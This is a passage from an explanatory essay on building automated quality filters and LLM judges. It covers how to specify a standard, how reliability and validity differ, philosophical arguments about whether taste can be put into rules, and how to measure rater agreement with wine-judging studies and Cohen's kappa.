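# Turning judgements of quality into automated filters: how to specify them, keep them consistent and answer for them

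## What an automated quality filter is

An automated quality filter is a computer system that scores how good each item in a large collection is, then keeps, rejects or demotes the item accordingly. Suppose a website receives a million essays and stories from its readers and wants to publish only those that are written well enough. An editor who spent two minutes on each text would need more than sixteen working years to read them all. So the editor reads a few thousand, and the site's engineers build a filter to treat the rest as the editor would.

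The *standard* is the editor's idea of good and bad writing, whether or not the editor has written it down. A *rater* is anyone who labels texts that the engineers use to build or test the machine. The editor is the only rater on this site, but a bigger site might hire dozens. The *scoring model* is the part of the machine that gives each text a score, say from 0 to 1, and the *cut-off* is the score below which the site rejects a text. With a cut-off of 0.6, the site publishes a story that scores 0.61 and rejects one that scores 0.59.

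Companies that train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use filters like this to pick usable text out of billions of web pages. Publishers use them to screen readers' comments. Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity. It handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and its users included the New York Times (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026). Jigsaw is closing the service, and its last day is December 31, 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). In Texas, a computer has graded many of the written answers in state school exams since December 2023 (KSAT, *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading*, 2026). Filters also check machine-written text before release. Netflix has run trials in which an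 LLM vets the short explanations that accompany its recommendations, hundreds of thousands of them a week (Kong, Tan and colleagues, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, 2026).

### Three parts that can change separately

A writer whose story the site rejected might blame the editor's taste, an inaccurate machine assessment of the story, or a threshold that is too high. Each complaint concerns a different part of the filter, and fixing one part may not fix the others.

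*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) makes similar distinctions. A *utility function* turns a document into a number, and a *selection mechanism* turns the number into a decision, often with a threshold. People have to decide separately what the number should measure, and in the survey it is usually whatever makes the eventual language model perform better. Developers of language models can therefore check a filter by training a model on the filtered text and measuring the result. The essay site has no such test and can only have somebody read what the filter kept and what it rejected.

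The cut-off is the easiest part of a filter to change. Developers usually discard pages in the wrong language before they assess quality. For Dolma and RefinedWeb, two large collections of English text, they used fastText, a program that estimates the probability that a page is in English. According to Albalak and colleagues, Dolma's makers dropped web pages that scored below 0.5, and RefinedWeb's makers dropped those below 0.65. A page that scores 0.6 therefore passes Dolma's language filter but not RefinedWeb's, even though both teams mean much the same thing by "English". A cut-off also doesn't have to be sharp. When OpenAI's researchers chose web pages for GPT-3, they used a random draw to let in some low-scoring pages, which makes sense if no collection of good examples contains every kind of good text.

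The scoring model can change while everything around it stays the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a changelog or letting users stay on an old version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a fixed collection of text snippets with a later version, about 10,000 snippets moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of an LLM score the same research proposals under the same instructions, and one upgrade changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%.

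A change in the standard is harder to notice, because it changes nothing in the filter itself. If the editor comes to prefer rougher, more personal travel writing, the site will go on accepting polished pieces until somebody rebuilds the scoring model or gives it new instructions. Sometimes the scoring model doesn't match the standard even at the start. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that its guidelines let raters apply the label when a comment met either condition alone. Perspective's scores therefore reflected a broader standard than the published definition.

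A cut-off only has meaning for a particular scoring model, even though the two can be changed separately. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve LLMs graded 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. They tracked the human scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and the most lenient differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. A pass mark of 600 would be easy to reach under one of them and hard to reach under another, so an engineer who swaps the scoring model and keeps the same cut-off has probably changed how strict the filter is.

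### Three kinds of scoring model

The simplest scoring models are rules written by hand. The makers of MassiveText, another training collection, discarded documents with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, and documents in which one repeated line made up over 30% of the text. Other developers drop any page that contains a word from a list of obscenities. To write such a rule, a person only has to choose a feature that a computer can count and set a threshold, and ideally look at a sample of what the rule removes. These rules don't include a reason why the feature should indicate quality, and they have effects that nobody intended. Albalak and colleagues note that banned-word lists remove legal and medical pages. They also describe a rule that removes files whose lines are nearly all the same length. It helps to clean up computer code, but on an essay site it would probably remove many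 poems that the editor never meant to exclude.

A *quality classifier* starts from examples. Somebody picks a *reference set* of items that stand for "good", and the classifier learns to tell them apart from ordinary items. A new text scores well if it resembles the reference set. For GPT-3, the reference set included Wikipedia and books. On the essay site, it could be the editor's two thousand favourite submissions. In a related method, raters label or score the examples one by one. The Texas scoring engine was trained this way, on thousands of answers that people had already graded. People can contribute a lot by choosing the examples, but the standard itself stays unstated. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that classifiers screening for unsafe content never receive the policy that guided the labelling and have to infer it from the labelled examples. A classifier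 may pick up something else that the good examples share. A copy of the GPT-3 filter, tried on high-school newspapers, gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

An *LLM judge* is a large language model given written instructions for grading. The instructions are usually a *rubric*, which *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines as a set of criteria with descriptions of the levels of performance. For the essay site, one criterion might be clarity, with a bottom level at which the reader has to guess what many sentences mean and a top level at which no sentence needs a second reading. The editor now has to put the standard into words, and should also label some texts to check whether the judge applies it as intended. In return, the site can revise the standard by editing a page of text.

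According to Rao and Callison-Burch, a rubric still leaves open the weight of each criterion, how to combine the verdicts, and what to do when a text gives too little to go on. The meaning of its words is also open. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that LLMs often apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the instructions. The instructions can also be careless. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three studies that had LLM judges rate the "fluency" of summaries from the same benchmark. One used the benchmark's definition but confused it with disfluency, a speech disorder; another made up its own definition; and the third gave none.

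An LLM judge is not always the best of the three kinds of filter. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples could still beat its model that reasons from a written policy, and that the reasoning model was slow and expensive to run on everything. In some domains, OpenAI ran small, fast classifiers first and used the reasoning model only on the content they flagged. The essay site could similarly use a rule to remove empty and duplicate submissions, a classifier for most of the rest, and an LLM judge for those near the cut-off.

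### False rejections and false passes

A filter can make two kinds of error. A *false rejection* is a good item that the filter rejects, such as a 45-word poem the editor would have loved, on a site with a 50-word minimum. A *false pass* is a poor item that the filter accepts, such as a mattress advertisement in the style of a memoir, which a classifier scores highly because it has the vocabulary of the editor's favourites. Items are good or poor by the standard, so counting either error requires asking a person whose judgement the filter is meant to copy. For a given scoring model, raising the cut-off reduces false passes but increases false rejections. Netflix prefers false rejections, because a rejected explanation only gets rewritten or dropped, while a bad one that passes reaches viewers.

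False rejections are easier to discover than false passes, which distorts the count of errors in Texas's exams. Schools there can ask for a person to rescore an answer. In spring 2026 they made 64,489 such requests for reading exams, nearly three times as many as the year before, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores, KSAT reports. Computers had originally given 58% of those scores and people 42%, but this doesn't show which make errors more often, because schools chose which answers to submit. Changes affected less than 0.5% of all the open-ended answers. That is a minimum for the share of wrong scores, because nobody rescored the answers that no school asked about, and schools have little reason to query a score that is too high. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, an earlier study that used a random sample, called the scoring accurate, reliable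 and fair.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how closely repeated judgements of the same item agree. If an unchanged story scores 0.71 on Monday and 0.48 on Tuesday, the scoring model is unreliable, at least for that story. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had LLM judges grade the same exam answers three times. One small model's repeated grades for an answer typically varied by 8% of full marks at low reasoning effort and by about 4% at high effort.

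*Validity* is how well the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. If the editor cares about storytelling and the scoring model marks down every story written in dialect because of its spelling, the scores are invalid for the editor's purpose, even if they are consistent. Chehbouni and colleagues describe random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

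A filter can be reliable but invalid. Suppose the essay site's scoring model just counts words, and the cut-off is 800. The same submission always gets the same score, but a writer whose 500-word submission fails can pass by pasting the text in twice, which doesn't improve it.

A word counter may agree fairly well with human raters in a test, because people tend to give longer essays higher marks. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between length and human scores on one set of student essays. The square of that correlation is about 0.5, so length alone accounts for about half of the variation in the scores. The agreement would last until writers found out how the filter worked.

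Real scoring models have had this weakness. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, describe an earlier essay scorer whose marks rose by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6 when researchers pasted a second copy of each response after the first. When they did the same with their employer's LLM-based scorer, the average mark fell slightly, from 3.11 to 2.82 out of 5. But *MMReview* (2025), a test of LLMs as reviewers of scientific papers, found that they gave longer papers higher scores, out of line with human reviewers. A correlation between length and score does not prove a bias, however. Lin found correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between the two among answers to the same question, but a comparison of the different writers showed no sign that the judges rewarded length itself. To test for a bias, somebody has to lengthen a text without improving it and see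 how the score changes.

A judge that gives everything the same score is also reliable, but its scores don't distinguish good work from bad. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare it to a thermometer stuck on one reading. After the upgrade in which most of the top selection changed, Zhang and Yang found that 93% of the proposals had the same score, even though the model still wrote a specific justification for each. Averaging a judge's scores over several runs doesn't make an invalid judge valid either. Sunkavalli found that it made essay scores more stable but no more accurate.

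Chen and colleagues therefore test a judge with two sorts of edit. Write *J*(*x*) for the verdict on a text *x*, and *J*(*Tx*) for the verdict after an edit *T*. *S* is the probability that *J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*) when the edit leaves the quality in question alone, for instance by changing only the formatting. *R* is the probability that *J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*) when the edit changes what the correct verdict would be. A valid judge needs both to be high. The welded thermometer has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, and the word counter's *S* falls when edits add padding. The researchers then had seven LLM judges decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, while human annotators decided which edits mattered. With the judges set to be about equally steady, *S* was 0.945 and *R* was 0.319, which means the verdict stayed the same about two times in three when an edit had changed the right answer.

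## Whether taste can be written down as rules

The editor of the essay site can usually tell within a page whether a story is well written. Automating that ability raises three questions. The first is whether the editor can *state* it as rules that a person without the ability could follow. The second is whether a machine can *predict* the editor's verdicts, with or without such rules. The third is whether the machine's verdict has any *authority*, so that a writer has a reason to accept a rejection when nobody has read the story.

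People often confuse whether good writing can be defined, whether a machine can recognise it, and whether the machine's verdict justifies telling writers that their stories are bad. A machine may be able to recognise good writing even if nobody can define it, just as most of us recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without being able to say how. But even if the machine agrees with the editor nine times in ten, that agreement doesn't entitle the site to tell other writers their stories are bad. A court wouldn't imprison someone on a bookmaker's prediction, even if the bookmaker could predict a jury's verdicts equally well.

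### Sibley's argument against rules

The philosopher Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) is still the standard argument that rules can't capture taste. Sibley divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a novel has many characters and deals with life in a manufacturing town. To tell that it is tightly knit, or that its characters never come to life, a reader needs taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things rather than personal liking. Words like "graceful", "delicate", "moving" and "trite" are aesthetic terms, while features like length, colour and shape are non-aesthetic.

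The argument's first premise is that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features. If a dancer is graceful, something makes her so, perhaps the speed of her steps or the line of her arm. It follows, according to the entry *Aesthetic Judgment* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2003), that two things can't differ aesthetically unless they also differ in some other way. A computer can measure many non-aesthetic features, but philosophers disagree about which ones aesthetic qualities depend on. Kendall Walton argued that these features always include a work's origins or its relation to other works. If he is right, a ghost story that was inventive in 1890 could be derivative if someone wrote the same words today, and a filter that reads only the text would miss the difference.

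The second premise is that no set of non-aesthetic features guarantees that an aesthetic term applies. Sibley reaches it by comparing aesthetic terms with other kinds of word. "Square" has a strict definition, four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but playing chess well can only count in favour of calling someone intelligent, and if we add enough other such abilities, nobody can reasonably deny that the word applies. An offer and an acceptance are enough for a "contract" unless something like fraud or duress defeats it. According to Sibley, "graceful" works like none of these. Even if you describe a vase to me as fully as you can in non-aesthetic words, I can still wonder whether it is graceful until I see it.

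Slimness, lightness and gentle curves typically go with grace, but nearly the same features go with being lanky, anaemic or insipid, so a list of them won't separate the graceful from the lanky. Other features can count for or against a work. Regular metre and rhyme give one poem its strength and make another monotonous. Sibley argues that a more precise description wouldn't help either, because the exact shade that makes one painting delicate can spoil another.

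He does allow that conditions can rule out an aesthetic term. A painting that consists only of a bar or two of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground can't be garish, and anyone who thinks it might be has misunderstood the word.

"Well written" is a more awkward case than "graceful" because it mixes the two groups. Part of it is spelling and grammar, which a person can check without taste. The editor could try to write down the rest as varied sentences, concrete nouns, no clichés and an opening that gets to the point, but a story can have all of these and still be lifeless. The editor could add that it must be lively, but "lively" is another aesthetic term, and somebody would still have to judge whether it applied. Short sentences make one story tense and another choppy. Negative conditions exist here, but they don't help the site much. A story told in a single 4,000-word sentence can't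 be terse, but it might be very good.

"Well written" is a verdict on merit, while Sibley's argument concerns more specific words. He says in a footnote that he would deny that there are criteria for "good" too, but he doesn't argue for it there. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought there were exactly three principles of merit: works are good for being unified, intense or complex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even if he was right, no law specifies what makes a work intense. A rubric that gives marks for vividness has the same gap. Even if vividness does make a story better, the reader or the LLM judge still has to decide whether a particular story is vivid.

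Critics have found exceptions to Sibley's claim, and he admitted some himself. Thinner glassware is often more delicate, and "elegant" may have conditions of the sort he denied. Ted Cohen and Peter Kivy objected that telling a graceful line from an ungraceful one takes no special faculty, since anybody can do it. These objections weaken his picture of taste as a rare sensitivity, but they don't provide a list of features that would let someone know a story was well written without reading it.

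### Predicting a taste without stating it

A filter can work without such a list. For Sibley, a set of features *C* is a sufficient condition only if having *C* puts the matter beyond question in every possible case. The essay site needs only that *P*(good | score ≥ *c*), the probability that a story scoring above the cut-off *c* is good, be high among the stories people actually submit, and that few good stories score below *c*. This statistical link can be strong even if no condition is sufficient, and a classifier can learn it from examples without anyone defining the quality. Sibley's argument allows for this, since he imagines a man with no sensitivity who works out rules of thumb by careful observation and frequently says the right thing about works of art.

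*Understanding Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning* (2020) describes an attempt to teach a neural network one artist's taste. The artist, Lomas, had sorted 1,774 images into categories and rated them. The researchers retrained the last layers of an image-recognition network on 1,421 of the images, and it chose his category for 87% of the remaining 353. Some of the categories, such as "nogrowth", sound more like descriptions than judgements of taste, so his ratings are a better test. A version trained on those ratings, which ran from 0 to 10, predicted them for the held-out images with a root mean square error of 0.716. That is a small error on such a scale, unless most of his ratings were close together.

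One person judging one kind of image is probably an easy case. *Understanding Machine Taste* (2026) sums up recent studies of large models as judges of creative work and reports that they pick up real aesthetic signals, but that their preferences may differ substantially from those of experts or people in general. Models can also differ from each other. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), four LLM judges compared people's critiques of images with models' critiques. Their ratings of how similar the two critiques in a pair were in substance agreed closely, with a mean rank correlation of 0.86. But when they chose the better critique, Claude Opus 5 agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 85.8% of pairs and with GPT-4o on only 52.4%, barely more than chance. Judges can therefore agree about what a text contains but disagree about how good it is, much as Sibley's argument would lead us to expect.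 A site that adopts an LLM judge without checking it against the editor is probably applying a taste that differs from the editor's.

Even very good predictions don't justify a verdict. Sibley's insensitive man has guessed that the vase is delicate without seeing that it is, so we might praise his ingenuity but not his taste. Jonker (2009), in *Aesthetic Realism and Metaphor*, sets out a related argument by the philosopher Roger Scruton that a critic who correctly picked out all the sad pieces of music, but saw no connection with the sadness of people, would have lost the point of sorting them. Most image scorers are in a similar position. *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot* (2025) notes that they may assess quality well in some cases but offer no interpretation of their scores.

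An LLM judge can at least write reasons, but they may have little to do with its score, as with the research proposals that Zhang and Yang's judge scored alike. Sibley's account of criticism suggests a way to use such comments anyway. A critic can't prove that a story strikes a false note, but can point to a line, compare it with another, try a metaphor, repeat the point, and hope that the listener comes to hear it. If a machine's comment leads an editor to reread the third paragraph and hear the false note, it has served the same purpose as a critic's comment, whether or not the machine noticed anything. But this requires an editor to read the story, which the filter is meant to avoid.

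Prediction also has trouble with work that is good in an unfamiliar way. The site can only estimate *P*(good | score ≥ *c*) from the kinds of story it has already received. Sibley's man has the same weakness, since a slight change in an object could ruin his calculations without warning. Measuring confidence helps with part of this problem. The network trained on Lomas's images was right more than 97% of the time on the half of the images where it was most confident, and 67.6% of the time on the least confident quarter. The essay site could send that quarter to the editor. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images. A story in a new form might get a low score with high confidence because it happens to resemble the site's past failures, and the editor would not see it.

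### Hume's rules and Hume's judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume accepts that beauty is a matter of feeling and exists only in the mind that perceives it. This seems to make every reader's taste equally good, but Hume also thinks it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. He therefore looks for a standard that can confirm one feeling and condemn another, and the essay seems to offer two such standards.

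Hume says the general rules of art come from observing what has pleased people in all countries and ages. That makes them more like the regularities in a statistical model than like definitions. He thinks the rules exist because some qualities naturally please human beings. *Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) offers modern evidence for a common basis of this kind. It reports that neural networks trained on different data represent aesthetic content more alike, which doesn't happen with unaesthetic images. But the networks all learned from material that people had already arranged, photographed and described, so they could be picking up shared conventions as well as any natural basis for taste.

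Hume lets experience override the rules. The Italian poet Ariosto mixes serious and comic styles and tells incoherent stories, and Hume thinks readers enjoy him in spite of these faults, for his force and invention. But if readers enjoyed the supposed faults themselves, they wouldn't be faults, and critics would have to give up the rules against them. Unfamiliar good work needs rules that can be revised in this way. A filter can't make these revisions alone, because the evidence against a rule is that readers enjoy stories that break it, and readers never see the stories the filter rejects.

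Hume's other standard is the joint verdict of "true judges". A true judge has five marks: strong good sense, delicacy of taste, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza says that two of his kinsmen once gave their opinion of a large cask of supposedly excellent wine. One said it was good except for a slight taste of leather, and the other said it was good but tasted of iron. Everyone laughed at them, but when the cask was emptied, an old key tied to a leather thong was found at the bottom.

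Hume adds that the two men's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but it would have been harder to convince the people who laughed. In criticism, the rules of art serve as proof, as the key did. A critic can get an opponent to accept a rule in a work where its effect is obvious, then show that it also applies in the disputed case, where the opponent felt nothing. An editor could test prospective raters by putting a mild version of a fault they all recognise into a good story and seeing who notices.

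The usual charge against Hume is that his account is circular. In Peter Kivy's version, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works. Filter builders can reason in the same circle if they choose raters for their good judgement, check that judgement by whether the raters prefer good stories, and define good stories as the ones the raters prefer.

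Good sense and freedom from prejudice are fairly safe from the charge of circularity, because we can check them against ordinary facts. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, argues that delicacy is the most exposed, and that Hume avoids the circle by relying on the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and still pleased them in Hume's London, so we can identify some good works without first identifying any good critics. Critics derive rules from those works, and we can then use the rules to tell who has delicacy. The judges are needed only after that, to assess whole works, because the rules deal with single merits and faults. In Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, one disciple's far hand is too large, and a viewer who spots it shows a good eye, but the fault is little help in judging the whole painting. On the essay site, this would mean testing raters on stories that generations of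 readers have admired, and then trusting them with new ones.

The answer works against the charge of circularity, but the test of time is imprecise. Windsor points out that Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. *Hume's Aesthetics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other readers of Hume see a regress rather than a circle, because somebody has to judge whether a critic's responses are delicate enough, and then somebody has to vouch for that judgement. The five marks also may not suit every art. Windsor suggests that some dance music may be best appreciated while intoxicated, which impairs good sense.

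Even true judges sometimes disagree, and Hume thinks some of their disagreements are blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding which preference is right. He still faults critics who approve of only one kind of writing and condemn the rest. An editor with a mild preference for plain prose can allow for it while reading, but a filter trained on that editor's choices may apply the preference to a million submissions without correcting for it.

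*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) compares Hume's judges with the people whose ratings companies use to train chatbots, and suggests that this training industrialises his standard. The comparison depends on how good the raters are. Hume thought true judges were rare even in the most polished ages, so the average opinion of thousands of available people isn't a joint verdict in his sense. How far real experts agree with each other, or even with themselves, has to be measured.

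### Kant and the verdict of a machine

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant argued in 1790 that a judgement of taste must meet two basic conditions. It must be subjective, meaning that it rests on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, and it must claim everyone's agreement. If I call a poem beautiful, I mean that you ought to find it beautiful too and are missing something if you don't, whereas if I like Canary wine and you don't, neither of us is mistaken. I can call the poem beautiful even if I expect most people to disagree, and on Kant's view most people can be wrong.

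A scoring model meets the first condition only if it feels pleasure in what it reads, and its accuracy is no reason to think it does. Its score at most predicts that the editor, or people like the editor, would approve, which isn't a demand for agreement. Kant compares this sort of knowledge to that of a good cook, who knows what most people will enjoy. The cook's judgements have what Kant calls general validity, but they don't make a universal claim. On this account, even a filter that predicted the editor perfectly would be like a cook who knows one guest's palate. If the editor had poor taste, the filter would correctly predict approval of bad stories.

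Many people may not share Kant's view of what they are claiming when they call something beautiful. *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), who asked more than two thousand people in 19 countries about an imagined disagreement over whether something was beautiful. In every population, the least popular answer was that one side was right and the other wrong. Philosophers have criticised the study, and people who say that beauty is relative often argue about films as if it weren't. But a writer who thinks nobody is ever right about such things has no more reason to accept the editor's verdict than the machine's.

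Kant also thought that other people's opinions couldn't settle whether something is beautiful. If I don't find a poem beautiful, a hundred people praising it don't prove me wrong. Richard Wollheim later stated a similar idea as the *acquaintance principle*, under which judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects. This matters for filters because a bare score is close to what philosophers call pure testimony, a verdict without supporting reasons.

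*Aesthetic Testimony* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews divides philosophers who reject such testimony, known as pessimists, into two groups. Some say it can't give anyone aesthetic knowledge. Others say it can, but that some further norm forbids us to form our judgements that way. Optimists, such as Jon Robson, think a reliable source can tell us that something is beautiful just as it can tell us that something is heavy. *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (2023) argues that a properly qualified version of the principle survives the usual counterexamples, while Tooming (2026) calls the principle's interpretation highly contentious.

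*Aesthetic Testimony* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2024) points out that a pessimist can use testimony as a prompt to go and look, so the essay site's editor can use scores to decide what to read first without settling the dispute. The site can also decline a story for lack of space without judging its merit. The problem arises when it tells a writer that a story is bad and nobody has read it.

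### What a filter builder can claim

Suppose the filter agrees with the editor on 90% of test stories and has just rejected a new one. If Sibley is right, the site can tell the writer about the 90% agreement, provided the new story resembles those in the test. The site can also enforce a word limit, as long as it presents the limit as a condition of entry and not as a judgement of the writing. It can't use the story's measurable features to prove anything about its quality. An average sentence length of 31 words might well have influenced the score, but plenty of good stories have long sentences.

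If the site has chosen its raters well, Hume's account allows it to make a bolder claim, that the filter copies people who have shown they notice merits and faults others miss, and that their taste is better than some others. The site would have to show how it tested the raters. It should also disclose any blameless preferences the filter has inherited from them, such as one for plain prose, so that a writer of ornate prose doesn't mistake a difference in temperament for a failing.

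On Kant's account, the site can use the filter's result to say only that the editor probably wouldn't like the story. Somebody has to read the story before the site can say that it is badly written and that the writer ought to agree. An optimist about testimony would let the site conclude that the story is weak if the filter had a good enough record, though the writer still wouldn't know why.

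## Choosing whose judgement to copy and measuring how far people agree

Before the essay site builds a filter to copy the editor's judgement, it should check whether that judgement is consistent. The test takes little work. The site can take forty stories the editor has already judged, remove the authors' names, mix them into a new pile a few months later and count how many verdicts change. It can then give the same forty to another reader and count how often the two people disagree.

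A rater's *self-agreement* is how often they give the same item the same verdict twice. It can be high even when agreement between raters is low. If the editor accepts a story in March and rejects it in July, no filter can match both verdicts, and a classifier trained on such labels learns partly from random variation. If the editor and the other reader are each consistent but disagree with each other, the site has to choose whose taste to copy, and collecting more labels won't help it choose.

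### Wine judges and the same wine twice

Stories are awkward to use for testing whether experts agree with themselves, because people remember them. Wine competitions offer unusually clean evidence because a judge can't recognise a repeated glass. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted a flight of 30 wines that included triplicate samples from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine everything from bronze to gold, and the rest fell somewhere in between. Only about half of the panels gave awards that depended solely on the quality of the wine.

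The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If editors are similar, their labels will be more useful for a filter that removes the worst stories than for one that picks the best.

Medals from different competitions are even less consistent. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) found that winning gold at one competition made a wine neither more nor less likely to win gold at another, and concluded that chance greatly influences which wines win gold.

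Other studies have found more agreement among judges. Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, looked at 54 judges who rated 2,811 wines in a commercial competition, and found a strong positive correlation between the ratings of most judges. About 10% of them gave ratings that looked no different from random numbers. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) reports that the correlations between pairs of judges in those data mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.7. *An Analysis of Wine Critic Consensus* reports moderately high agreement between most pairs of American wine publications on 853 wines. These results may conflict with Hodgson's less than they seem to, because a correlation uses the whole range of scores, while a gold medal depends on small differences near the top, where judges are least consistent.

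Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, compared wine judging with medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. In every field, people agreed with their own earlier judgements more than with each other's. On average, wine judges did substantially worse than the others on both measures, and Ashton found little support for regarding them as experts. But individuals varied enormously in all seven fields, so a site should test the particular people whose judgement it means to copy rather than rely on their profession's reputation. Editors of fiction may well be closer to wine judges than to meteorologists, who soon learn whether their forecasts were right.

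Self-agreement means little if a judge gives every wine the same score. A study summarised by UC Davis checked for this by comparing how much each judge's scores varied between wines with how much they varied for the same wine. Most of the judges scored the same wine consistently and gave different wines widely different scores. The editor's forty repeated stories should therefore include good, bad and middling ones.

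The conditions of judging also affect scores. Bodington's 2023 review describes an experiment in which judges scored New Jersey wines higher when told they came from California, and Californian wines lower when told they came from New Jersey. It also describes 8,400 ratings under a system that awards bronze, silver and gold at 80, 85 and 90 points. The scores bunched just below those thresholds, which suggests that many judges chose the medal first and then a number to fit. The essay site can avoid some of this by hiding writers' names, shuffling the order of the stories for each rater and not telling raters the cut-off.

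### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two readers each decide whether to keep or reject the same 100 texts, with these results:

| | Reader B keeps | Reader B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A keeps | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Reader A rejects | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 70 texts, but some of that agreement would happen even if neither of them had read a word. If both kept 65% of the texts at random, they would both keep 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% of them and both reject 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25%, and so agree on 54.5%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the readers actually fill:

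κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the readers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. For larger groups, researchers often use a related measure called Fleiss' kappa. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) uses it because it handles more than two raters and allows for unequal numbers of each label.

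The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two stricter readers might both reject 68 of the 100 texts, both keep 2 and disagree on the other 30, with each keeping 15 of those. They also agree on 70 texts, but each keeps only 17, so chance agreement is about 0.72 and kappa is about −0.06. They agree on only two texts to keep, so their verdicts are almost no help to the site in deciding which stories to publish.

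*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of about 24,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, with a reported agreement of 92%. Most of that agreement was about tweets that were clearly not hate speech. A majority of raters called only 5% of the tweets hate speech, and all the raters did so for only 1.3%.

There is no kappa above which a standard is safe to automate. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) cite a kappa of 0.27 for a well-known collection of emotion labels, which they describe as low, and 0.46 for one of hate speech, which they describe as moderate. Experienced people don't necessarily agree more. Gordon and colleagues report a kappa of 0.46 among moderators of a popular Reddit forum, although the moderators were all enforcing the same forum's rules.

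A low kappa shows that one reader's labels are a poor substitute for another's on those texts, but not why. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) points out that measures like kappa don't distinguish ambiguous items from unreliable raters. The readers may have been tired, understood the question differently or had different tastes. Fine-grained scales also produce more disagreement than a choice between two labels.

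Having raters label the same item twice can separate some of these causes. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time. Gordon and colleagues used repeated labels to estimate how often a rater slips, which means giving a label that differs from the one they would give most often. If slips occur independently with probability *p*, a rater who labels the same item twice will contradict themselves with probability *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), because exactly one of the two labels must be a slip. Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million online comments contains about 100,000 repeated labels. Among comments that 55 to 60% of raters called toxic, *r* was 0.291, which gives *p* = 0.176. The average *p* over the whole collection was about 0.12.

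That changes how we read the table of 100 texts. If both readers slip on 12% of texts, they will split on about 21 of the 100 (*r* = 0.21) even if their tastes are identical. Let *d* be the share of texts on which their settled opinions differ. The expected share of splits is *d*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*)*r*, and setting this to 0.30 gives *d* ≈ 0.15. So the readers may truly disagree about only 15 texts, and more than half of the 30 splits may be accidents. The calculation assumes that slips are equally likely on every text, but Jigsaw's raters slipped more on contested comments.

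### Asking for raters' own views or for someone else's

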